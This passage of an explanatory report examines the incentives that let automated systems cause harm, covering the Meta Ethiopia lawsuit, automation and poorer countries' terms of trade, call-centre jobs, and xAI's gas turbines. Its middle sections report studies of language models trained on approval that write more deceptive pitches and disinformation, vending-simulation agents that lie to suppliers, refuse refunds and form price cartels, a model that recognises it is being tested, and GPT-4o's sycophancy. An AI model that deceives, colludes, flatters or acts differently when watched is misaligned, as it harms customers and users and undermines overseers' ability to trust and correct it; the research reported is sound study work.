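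In April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi ruled that the Ethiopian case could go ahead in Kenya because moderators based in Nairobi had reviewed Facebook's posts, allAfrica's *Ethiopia* reported. Sama, the contractor that employed them, stopped that work in March 2023, three months after the plaintiffs filed their case. Meta may have had nothing to do with the timing, but the ruling still gives companies an incentive to leave posts unread, since hiring reviewers in a country gives its courts a reason to hear claims that the company might otherwise avoid.

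The judge also found the questions important enough to need a panel of several judges, and Meta asked for permission to appeal. As of November 2026, nearly four years after the filing, the two sides were still arguing about whether the plaintiffs could add new evidence.

If the case reaches a full hearing, causation will probably be harder to establish than jurisdiction. The plaintiffs say that Facebook's recommendation system promoted the posts. If 50,000 people saw an accusation, and only 20,000 of them would have seen it in a feed ordered by time, then ranking supplied the other 30,000, or 60 per cent of the audience. That would be strong evidence against the design of the feed, but a claim over one death also depends on whether the killers were among those 30,000 and whether they would have attacked anyway. They could have heard the accusation from a colleague or a neighbour. Only Meta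 has the records needed to calculate ranking's share of the audience, and perhaps nobody has the evidence to establish what the killers would have done without it.

New Mexico avoided this problem by suing over Meta's public statements. A regulator with access to Meta's records could also avoid it, by acting on the 60 per cent without tracing any particular killing, but a bereaved family can't do either of these things.

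### A loss that breaks no law

Poorer countries may also lose from learning systems that work as their makers promise. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI that replaces labour can leave whole countries worse off, because many of them rely on supplying cheap labour in world trade. The damage comes through a country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports.

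In their model, the world makes its output Y from capital K and labour L:

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

The exponent α (alpha) is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. The poor country has only labour, which it exports in the form of simple goods, so its terms of trade equal the wage:

wage = (1 − α) × Y / L

A labour-saving invention raises α. Businesses adopt it if the world has more than one unit of capital per unit of labour, because it then increases output. The wage feels two opposing effects. Output per worker rises, which pushes the wage up, while labour's share of that output falls. For a small rise in α, the second effect wins if

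K/L < e^(1/(1 − α))

Suppose the world has 300 units of capital and 100 of labour, and capital's share of income, α, rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output rises 12 per cent, from 155.2 to 173.2, but the wage falls from 0.93 to 0.87. The income of a country with 20 units of labour and no capital falls from 18.6 to 17.3. The rest of the world gains 19.3, more than enough to cover that country's loss of 1.3. A government could arrange such compensation within one country through taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution exists to do it across borders, and that governments look after their own citizens first.

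The result depends on capital being fairly scarce. With 1,000 units of capital instead of 300, the same invention would raise the wage by 5 per cent. It is also a short-run result. Higher returns encourage people to invest, and in the simplest version of the model, the additional capital eventually leaves workers better off than before. Korinek and Stiglitz show that this may not happen if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, because its owners may then collect the gains.

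### Whether a lower price is a harm

Most economists would hesitate to put losses from automation in the same category as incitement on Facebook. Suppose a call centre in Manila charges an American bank $10 for an hour of work, then cuts its price to $8 to keep the contract when a chatbot becomes available. The centre and its workers lose $2, but the bank gains $2. When a factory's smoke damages a neighbour's lungs, nobody gains what the neighbour loses. Economists call the call centre's kind of loss a pecuniary externality, and the usual advice is that firms should ignore it. Firms would make very few better products if they had to avoid every loss those products cause to competitors and their workers.

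The advice rests on theorems that competitive markets are efficient. Korinek and Stiglitz reply that these theorems take technology as given, and that no similar theorem shows that markets choose the right inventions. When people lack information or cannot insure themselves, losses caused by price changes can make an economy less efficient as well as less equal. For example, a 22-year-old in Manila cannot buy insurance against her occupation disappearing, and an inventor in California has no reason to consider how an invention affects wages in the Philippines.

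These are good reasons for governments to act, for example by using taxes and research funding to favour technology that makes workers more useful. They give less reason to expect firms to hold back. A platform that reduces the reach of incitement loses a little engagement, but a company that refuses to automate calls loses the whole product, and its customers can buy the same thing elsewhere. It also faces no legal penalty for automating, so pF is zero. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. An operator that declined to offer such savings would probably lose its contracts to one that did.

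### What has happened to call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for the effect, since they export labour directly and compete with chatbots. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009, only the latest eight showed a year-on-year fall in headcount.

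The decline in call-centre jobs began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. Stronger evidence comes from middle-income countries, where call centres grew in step with other office work before ChatGPT. Since then they have stalled or shrunk while other white-collar employment has kept growing, so a general slowdown can't explain the change. Of the call-centre workers who change jobs, about 11 per cent move to better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

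The industry looks healthier in the Philippines, where contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Both sets of figures may be right if companies are cutting staff faster in rich countries than in Manila, or moving work to Manila. AI may also help such exporters. An economist quoted by Fortune suggested that better language tools make it easier to hire people across borders, much as automatic translation once increased exports on eBay.

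In July 2026 IBPAP, the trade association for Philippine outsourcing, projected that the industry would employ between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers by 2028, down from its earlier target of 2.5 million (IBPAP, 2026). The industry employed 1.9 million in 2025. IBPAP gave AI and foreign competition as reasons for the lower figure, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). The Straits Times notes that the old target would have required growth of 9.6 per cent a year, but the industry was growing at 3.7 per cent, so part of the cut corrects an unrealistic plan.

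Korinek and Stiglitz's argument concerns the price of exported labour, so headcounts test it only indirectly. As a rough check, the association's figures put revenue per worker at about $21,000 in 2025, and its projections imply about $23,500 in 2028. This rise does not suggest a collapse in the terms of trade, but a worker who handles more calls with the help of AI can bring in more revenue even while the price of each call falls, and the employer may keep the difference. Wages would be a better test. The pay cuts that Revelio Labs found were among people who had left call centres, so they are little evidence of what call-centre work now pays per hour.

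## Language models trained to win customers and please users

Language models that now compete with call centres can also write advertisements, bargain with suppliers and advise people about their health or marriages. A model's owner can count sales and approving clicks within seconds and train the model to get more of both. People take much longer to discover that a sales pitch was false or that advice users liked was bad, and often they never find out.

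### Training a model to sell

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training a model only to win over an audience affects its honesty. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: writing a one-paragraph sales pitch from an Amazon description of an electronic product, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. They always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

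A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, some of them from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, the model in training wrote two pitches, and each character commented on both and chose one.

El and Zou tried two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning discards the pitch that fewer characters chose and adjusts the model to make the winner more likely. Training minimises

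loss = −log P(winning pitch | product)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to writing that pitch. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the characters said:

loss = −log P(winning pitch | product) − Σ log P(comment | product, both pitches)

The sum runs over the 20 characters. The model can learn from a comment which part of a pitch worked, whereas a vote applies to the whole pitch. Neither formula has a term for accuracy, so a false claim that wins votes counts as a success.

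After training, the models wrote messages for 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o answered a fixed question about each message. For sales, the question was whether the pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice, in the wording of American consumer law. For "disinformation", it was whether the message contained any number, such as a death toll, that was not in the source, so false statements without numbers were missed. El and Zou checked 20 messages by hand for each of their five questions. Their answers matched GPT-4o's on 18 of the 20 for four questions, and on 16 for the fifth, which asked whether a post encouraged unsafe behaviour.

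*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reports in its abstract 6.3 per cent more sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and 7.5 per cent more engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The gains and the harms are in different units. A model competing against a copy of itself would win 50 per cent of the time, so "6.3 per cent more sales" means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of the time. The 14.0 per cent is a relative rise in the rate of deceptive marketing, from 2.28 per cent to 2.60 per cent.

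The sales and election figures also pair gains from one training run with harms from another. The table lists each harm beside the win rate of the model that produced it.

| Task, model and method | Win rate against the untrained model | What GPT-4o flagged | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Deceptive pitch | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
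| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Number not in the source | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Number not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Number not in the source | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

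The sales result is weak because the whole 14 per cent increase comes from one of GPT-4o's three passes over the pitches. On the first pass, it flagged 18 pitches by the untrained Llama and 28 by the trained one. On each of the other two passes, it flagged 26 from each model.

The social media result for Qwen is much firmer. Posts with an unsupported number rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and the three passes agreed closely. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. Across a million posts, the same increase would add about 31,000 posts with unsupported numbers. But Llama, trained in the same way on the same articles, added fewer unsupported numbers than before training.

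El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive pitches and populist language again rose by nearly a fifth on average. Unsupported numbers in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The rise in populist language thus held up best when the audience changed. People would also dispute its harm the most, because El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for phrases such as "the system is broken", which a candidate may sincerely believe.

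The researchers also asked 38 people to compare pitches Llama wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the simulated result, so the training made pitches more persuasive to real people too. False claims might still be less profitable in a real shop, because a buyer who receives a plastic phone case instead of the promised silicone one can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims that the simulated users let pass.

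The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a constraint would lower the win rate. Suppose a filter caught all of Qwen's posts with unsupported numbers and the model replaced each with an ordinary post. Even if all the caught posts had won their contests and only half of the replacements did, the win rate would drop from 57.5 to 55.1 per cent, leaving at least two-thirds of the gain. An account owner who cared about accuracy could accept that loss, but one who expected no penalty would still have no reason to install the filter.

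A model supplier can instead constrain its customers. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the other two. Election propaganda could easily cause a scandal for OpenAI, while a misleading description of a phone case is very unlikely to.

### A vending machine run for profit

The behavior of small models trained for an hour or two is weak evidence of how the best current models behave. Those have had far more training, some of it to discourage deception. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests such models by giving them a business to run. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model receives $500 and a simulated vending machine and has a year to make money. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business.

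The instructions tell the model that it will be judged solely on its "bank account balance" at the end of the year. Those given to Claude Opus 4.7 also tell it to do "whatever it takes". A human manager with the same orders might still worry about a lawsuit (pF in the firm's test) or a damaged reputation (R), but the instructions mention neither.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) examines the reasoning and emails of three newly released models and compares them with earlier ones. Because models often misremember prices, the testers counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had deliberately made the statement up.

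| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
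| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Lying could be profitable. In one run, Opus 5.5 was buying sodas at $1.35 each, and its supplier refused to lower the price. It then told a second supplier that the first one charged $1.00. The second supplier had no way to check the claim and matched the invented price. On ten cans a day, that would save nearly $1,300 over a year.

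TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A customer who gets a stale snack loses a couple of dollars and is unlikely to pursue a company over it.

In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. The Q-learning programs described earlier kept prices high without being able to communicate, but language models can propose prices to one another, and several did. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed one in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, and in one game it planned to become a rival's wholesaler to control the rival's prices.

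These agreements did not hold well. In a July contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic reported that Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000, according to TechFeed. Some press reports quoted Opus 5's $11,182 from the solo version, which gave the impression that it had won the contest.

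For a real firm, a cartel of this kind would be riskier than one between Q-learners. An email that proposes a minimum price is evidence of an agreement, which American law requires, so p is much higher than when prices rise without any communication. p is also higher for lies to suppliers, though to a lesser degree, because the emails survive and a supplier with a large enough loss could demand them in court.

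The models' behavior varied from release to release in 2026, with no steady trend. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped bargaining deceptively, but that Fable 5 then started again. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding but still lied. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 quoted true prices and GPT-6 Astra never lied, but the cheaper GPT-6 Sol did. All of these models can lie convincingly, so the differences probably come from how the companies trained each one.

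The scores don't show how much money a model gives up by being honest. Astra's first place shows that a model can earn the most without lying, though it might have earned even more by lying. The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 can't be explained by a refusal to collude, because those balances come from the solo version, where there is nobody to collude with.

Companies see some value in a reputation for honest models. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive publicised GPT-5.5's win over Opus 4.7 in the competitive version of Vending-Bench, according to Blockchain News' *GPT-5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs Vending-Bench Arena*, which attributes the win to transparent tactics. Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models five days before the story of the model's cartels appeared, according to TechFeed. Both companies had a reason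 to care because an outsider had read thousands of messages and published the results, whereas a shop owner using the same model would normally check the bank balance rather than the messages.

A model may also behave well in a simulation because it recognises that it is being tested. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending test and recalled details from the paper describing it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, placed small orders at poor prices and finished twelfth. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audits of a related model, Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of them, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic says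 little about whether this influence makes its models behave better or worse. A model might be more willing to cheat if it concludes that no real person will be harmed, so the misconduct in these simulations is uncertain evidence too.

Real trading would be a better guide, but there is not much of it yet. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which opened in December 2026, lets models start online businesses with real money. Each of the first fifteen businesses on display had lost between $18 and $503. They had made 12 sales between them, so the models had had little opportunity to cheat customers.

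### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already released a model made worse by training on approval. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described how the new version praised almost any idea users put to it, including delusions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

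AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this behaviour got into the product. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, which are scored on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each reply. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

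A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose training scores each answer by

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on approval. A user asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.6, and a flattering one has 0.5 and 0.9. With w at 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.62, so training favours candour. With w at 0.6, the scores are 0.68 and 0.74, and training favours flattery. Nobody at the company has to want flattery for this to happen, and w may rise without anyone choosing a new value for it, simply because somebody adds another signal that also tracks approval.

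Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and people seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone, and none of them specifically flagged sycophancy.

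OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time, had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, and discouraged flattery in its published guidelines for its models. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests for deception and false statements mainly tracked progress over time. The company knew about this side effect but had not yet measured it, as constrained training would require.

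Managers therefore had to choose between good figures and a few experts' unease. They released the update because users liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Meta, by contrast, knew for years that a large share of its advertising revenue came from scams and still weighed each countermeasure against lost sales.

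The difference is partly due to who noticed the fault. Anyone could see it by typing a foolish idea into ChatGPT, and could post the reply for others to laugh at. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. The users were also the customers, and they could easily switch to rival chatbots. The fix was easy too, because OpenAI still had the previous version. The company gave up whatever extra approval the A/B test had found, but no important source of revenue depended on the update. R was therefore large and L was small, and OpenAI acted within days without waiting for a court or a regulator.

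OpenAI also promised changes that would matter for less obvious faults. It said it would test for sycophancy before launch, offer some versions to volunteers first, and block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. In its first statement, it said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Flattery that nobody complains about

A slightly flattering model gives its maker less reason to act. The user in the example presses the thumbs-up button a few seconds after reading that the restaurant is a fine idea. If the restaurant fails two years later, he doesn't go back and change his rating, and he may not connect the loss with the advice.

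Harm of this kind can also be too rare for a small test to find. Suppose mild flattery pleases most people but leads one user in 10,000 into a serious mistake. An A/B test on 10,000 people would contain about one such case among thousands of positive ratings. Among 500 million users, there would be about 50,000 cases. The person hurt may also not be a user. OpenAI wrote that the April version fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and someone whose spouse gets such advice during a quarrel cannot rate the response.

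A firm that removes mild flattery can expect complaints from people who liked it. In April 2025, users of ChatGPT complained of too much flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. Many users, possibly including some who had complained in April, found the new model cold and asked for the old one back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some users missed GPT-4o's style or abilities more than its praise, and the switch had been abrupt, but the protest still shows that L is not always small.

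The pressure to keep users coming back continued after the rollback. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the tests before the April launch had been more likely to return daily to the flattering version, and that in October the head of ChatGPT had set staff a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI had said in August that it did not aim to hold people's attention, and that it tracked whether they returned because this showed that the product was useful. Return visits are a less reliable measure of usefulness for a chatbot that people confide in than for a spreadsheet program, because a user may come back daily for good advice or out of dependence on being agreed with, and the count does not distinguish between the two. The feed that ranked posts by predicted comments had a similar flaw.

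Lawsuits can address some of the harm that ratings miss. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company designed it to foster dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. He died two weeks before the April update was complete, so the case concerns a version the public had not complained about and OpenAI had seen no need to withdraw.

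His parents could see on his phone what the system wrote to him and when, a record that the family of Meareg Amare in Ethiopia lacked. A court still has to decide how far those messages contributed to their son's death, but nobody has to work out who saw them. That makes p fairly high for the most serious harms. A man who lost his savings on a restaurant has the same kind of record, but he would have to persuade a lawyer that the chatbot's enthusiasm, and not his own, was to blame.

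## Ecological damage: fishing quotas and gas turbines for data centres

The family of a teenager who confided in a chatbot has the messages as evidence, but damage to wildlife or to a city's air rarely leaves such a clear record. A learning system can cause such damage in two ways. If it manages a natural resource, its objective may leave out part of the natural world. Any large system also needs electricity, which may come from a power plant that pollutes, whatever the system has learned.

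### A quota that counts only one fish

A fishing quota is the amount that boats may catch in a year. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical fishery that sets its quota by reinforcement learning. A developer trains a system on a simulation of one fish stock to find the quotas that give the largest long-run catch. Officials then measure the real stock and look up the system's recommended quota. Most such uses were still proposals in 2022.

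A system trained on one species cannot learn how its quotas affect the others. Chapman and colleagues expect that simulating the wider food web would produce different quotas, which is true if the other species affect the catch. But a seabird that eats some of the fish may hardly affect the catch, in which case the system will not account for the bird until somebody adds it to the objective.

Suppose the boats catch sandeels, small fish that puffins feed to their chicks. All the figures here are invented. Without fishing, the stock would be 1 million tonnes. A stock of N million tonnes grows each year by

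growth = 0.4 × N × (1 − N)

million tonnes, and the boats can take that much every year without shrinking the stock. Growth is highest when N is 0.5, so a system that maximises the long-run catch keeps the stock at 500,000 tonnes. The boats then catch 100,000 tonnes a year and earn $50m, at $500 a tonne. If every 10 tonnes of sandeels in the sea supports one pair of puffins, there are 50,000 pairs, half as many as there would be without fishing.

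If fishing is allowed to reduce the colony by no more than 30,000 pairs, the stock has to stay at 700,000 tonnes and the catch falls to 84,000 tonnes. In the last column, λ is the yearly profit lost by protecting one more pair.

| Pairs of puffins | Sandeel stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Yearly profit | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | $50m | $0 |
| 55,000 | 550,000 | 99,000 | $49.5m | $200 |
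| 60,000 | 600,000 | 96,000 | $48m | $400 |
| 70,000 | 700,000 | 84,000 | $42m | $800 |

The limit costs $8m a year, and protecting the last pair costs $800. Protecting the first 5,000 pairs costs only $500,000 in total, or 1 per cent of profit. Without a limit, even these pairs are lost, because the system takes any increase in the catch, however small.

Before adding the limit, somebody would have to count nests for years and show that the birds were short of sandeels rather than suffering from disease or bad weather. Fishing companies record what they land but have no commercial reason to pay for a survey that might reduce their quota, whereas a government can pay for one. Britain closed its North Sea waters to sandeel fishing in 2024, largely to protect seabirds, though no learning system was involved.

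Chapman and colleagues doubt that a court would hold the developer liable if the fish stock collapsed. A negligence claim requires foreseeable harm, and the developer could argue that the system learned its policy from experience that nobody controlled. Chapman and colleagues recommend open software, consultation with the communities that depend on the resource, and clearer rules about who is responsible. Open software would let outsiders see that the objective omits puffins, but they would still need the survey to show that the omission matters.

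### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok in data centres called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The electricity grid could not supply them as quickly as xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas turbines. These emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Grok's training objective does not affect how much the turbines emit, so the relevant constraint is on the power plant.

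Much of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit by the NAACP, an American civil-rights organisation. According to its *Complaint* (2026), xAI's first Memphis site had 16 turbines by August 2024 and 35 by the end of March 2025, all without an air permit. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment, which could run for up to 364 days without a permit. xAI later obtained a permit for different turbines, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. At a public meeting, an xAI executive said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at the first site.

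For its second Memphis data centre, xAI built a power plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. It told the state's environmental regulator on 25 July 2025 that it believed it could run turbines there without permits. The regulator agreed four days later, provided that each turbine stayed on its trailer and spent less than twelve months on the site.

| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Basis of the count |
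|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 3 | Emails from the company's consultant |
| October 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs |
| January 2026 | 27 | Aerial photographs |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| July 2026 | 59, then 69 | State regulator |

The June figure comes from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The count of 59 comes from the regulator's emails, reported in July in Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026). By the end of July, the regulator had counted 69 turbines, and the plant's capacity was about 1,775 megawatts (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). Not every turbine on the site was running. Thermal images from October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 in operation.

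### How the pollution stayed within the rules

Federal law requires a permit before anyone builds a plant that could emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in an area like Southaven. The permit obliges the owner to use the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year, nearly seven times the threshold. But the regulator had classed them as mobile, like trucks, so it required no permit and set no limit on their emissions. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the plaintiffs point out that a turbine can weigh more than 200,000 pounds and stretch 100 feet, about as long as two semi-trailers.

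The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled in January 2026 that such turbines need permits before they can run. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) reports that a drone with a thermal camera filmed several of them running nearly two weeks later.

A permit would have cut emissions substantially. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines of other models for the same site. They can generate 1,200 megawatts and are allowed to emit 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. The 27 temporary turbines could emit 3.4 tons per megawatt, about ten times as much. Some of the temporary turbines had equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, but the larger models had only water injection, a weaker control.

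The figure of 1,700 tons is an estimate of what the turbines could emit, and measurements of the air are few and disputed. The City of Memphis commissioned tests near the first data centre on two days in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants it checked. Critics replied that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. That August, TIME reported that University of Tennessee researchers had used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide around the site had risen by 79 per cent since xAI arrived. Satellite data cover the whole column of air rather than what people breathe at street level, and a peak can rise far more than the average. Particle News reported that an official in Mississippi said the permanent turbines there would not expose any nearby resident to unhealthy pollution.

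Ozone monitors in Memphis and the Southaven area have recorded levels above the federal standard for several years, starting before xAI's turbines arrived. The monitors register pollution from cars, factories and power plants together, so they can't show how much comes from xAI. A resident whose asthma gets worse would struggle to prove that the turbines were the cause.

The NAACP has to show that its members have a stake in the dispute and that the turbines lacked a required permit. It does not have to trace an illness to the turbines, which would be much harder. Taiwan's advertiser rule has the same advantage. But an exemption can end the violation without reducing the pollution.

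### What waiting would have cost

Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that AI data centres can bring in $10m to $12m a year for each megawatt. The first 27 turbines have a capacity of 495 megawatts, which would be worth $13.6m a day in revenue at the lower figure. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. The NAACP makes three claims, so the maximum would be about $373,000 a day if the court found one continuing violation under each.

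A data centre that trains models may earn less than Cleanview's estimate, and revenue is not profit. Even if only a tenth of the revenue were profit, each day spent waiting for a permit would cost xAI nearly $1.4m, almost four times the penalty. In the firm's test, L would exceed F, so even certain detection would not make the company wait. The result depends heavily on how a court counts violations, as it did in New Mexico's case against Meta. Counting each of the 27 turbines separately under each claim would raise the maximum penalty to about $10m a day.

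Most of L here is the cost of delay. Pollution controls cost money too, but the company accepted them on the permanent turbines and fitted some to the temporary ones before anyone sued. It was much less willing to leave its chips idle while it applied for a permit.

### The case for the plant

xAI's legal defence is that it asked the regulator first and relied on the answer. This is a good argument against punishing the company, though it does nothing for the people downwind. The company has also spent $7m on a wall to reduce the noise, which Gaffney found still carried into nearby homes. When it applied for the permanent turbines, it promised jobs and lasting economic growth, according to the Mississippi Free Press.

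IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reports that Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, asked the court to protect "vital state and national interests" and cited about $20bn of investment by xAI. In Memphis, the mayor has defended the project for the taxes it pays, and the city decided to spend a quarter of xAI's city property taxes within five miles of the data centre. This spending gives some of the affected neighbourhoods a share in the gains but does not help people in Mississippi who live beside the power plant.

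These benefits also affect p, the detection probability, which includes the chance that someone in authority acts on what is already known. Mississippi's regulator works for a state that wants the investment. In emails about the permit for the permanent turbines, state and federal officials mentioned a "rush to get this permit finalized" and a "directive from my upper management". The federal government also had an interest. The Pentagon had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200m, and in June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case, partly on national security grounds.

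The court refused on 19 October. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI its view, but held that this view did not bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. She has not yet decided whether xAI is liable or what it would have to pay.

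The company had meanwhile agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines. *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026) reported the agreement on 31 July 2026, a day before the first turbine would have been there for a year. The company said the removal would take another year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*), so some turbines will probably stay longer than the twelve months the exemption allowed. It had shut down 11 by the end of August (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*).

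The permanent plant is going ahead. The NAACP appealed against its permit, arguing that the state should have made xAI pay for emission cuts elsewhere because the area already fails the federal smog standard. The state's permit board upheld the permit after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The company also faces possible fines of $6.1m over alleged breaches of its water permits (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026). At Cleanview's lower rate, the first 27 turbines would support that much revenue in about eleven hours. Musk has announced two more data centres for the site (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

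### Putting a price on the pollution

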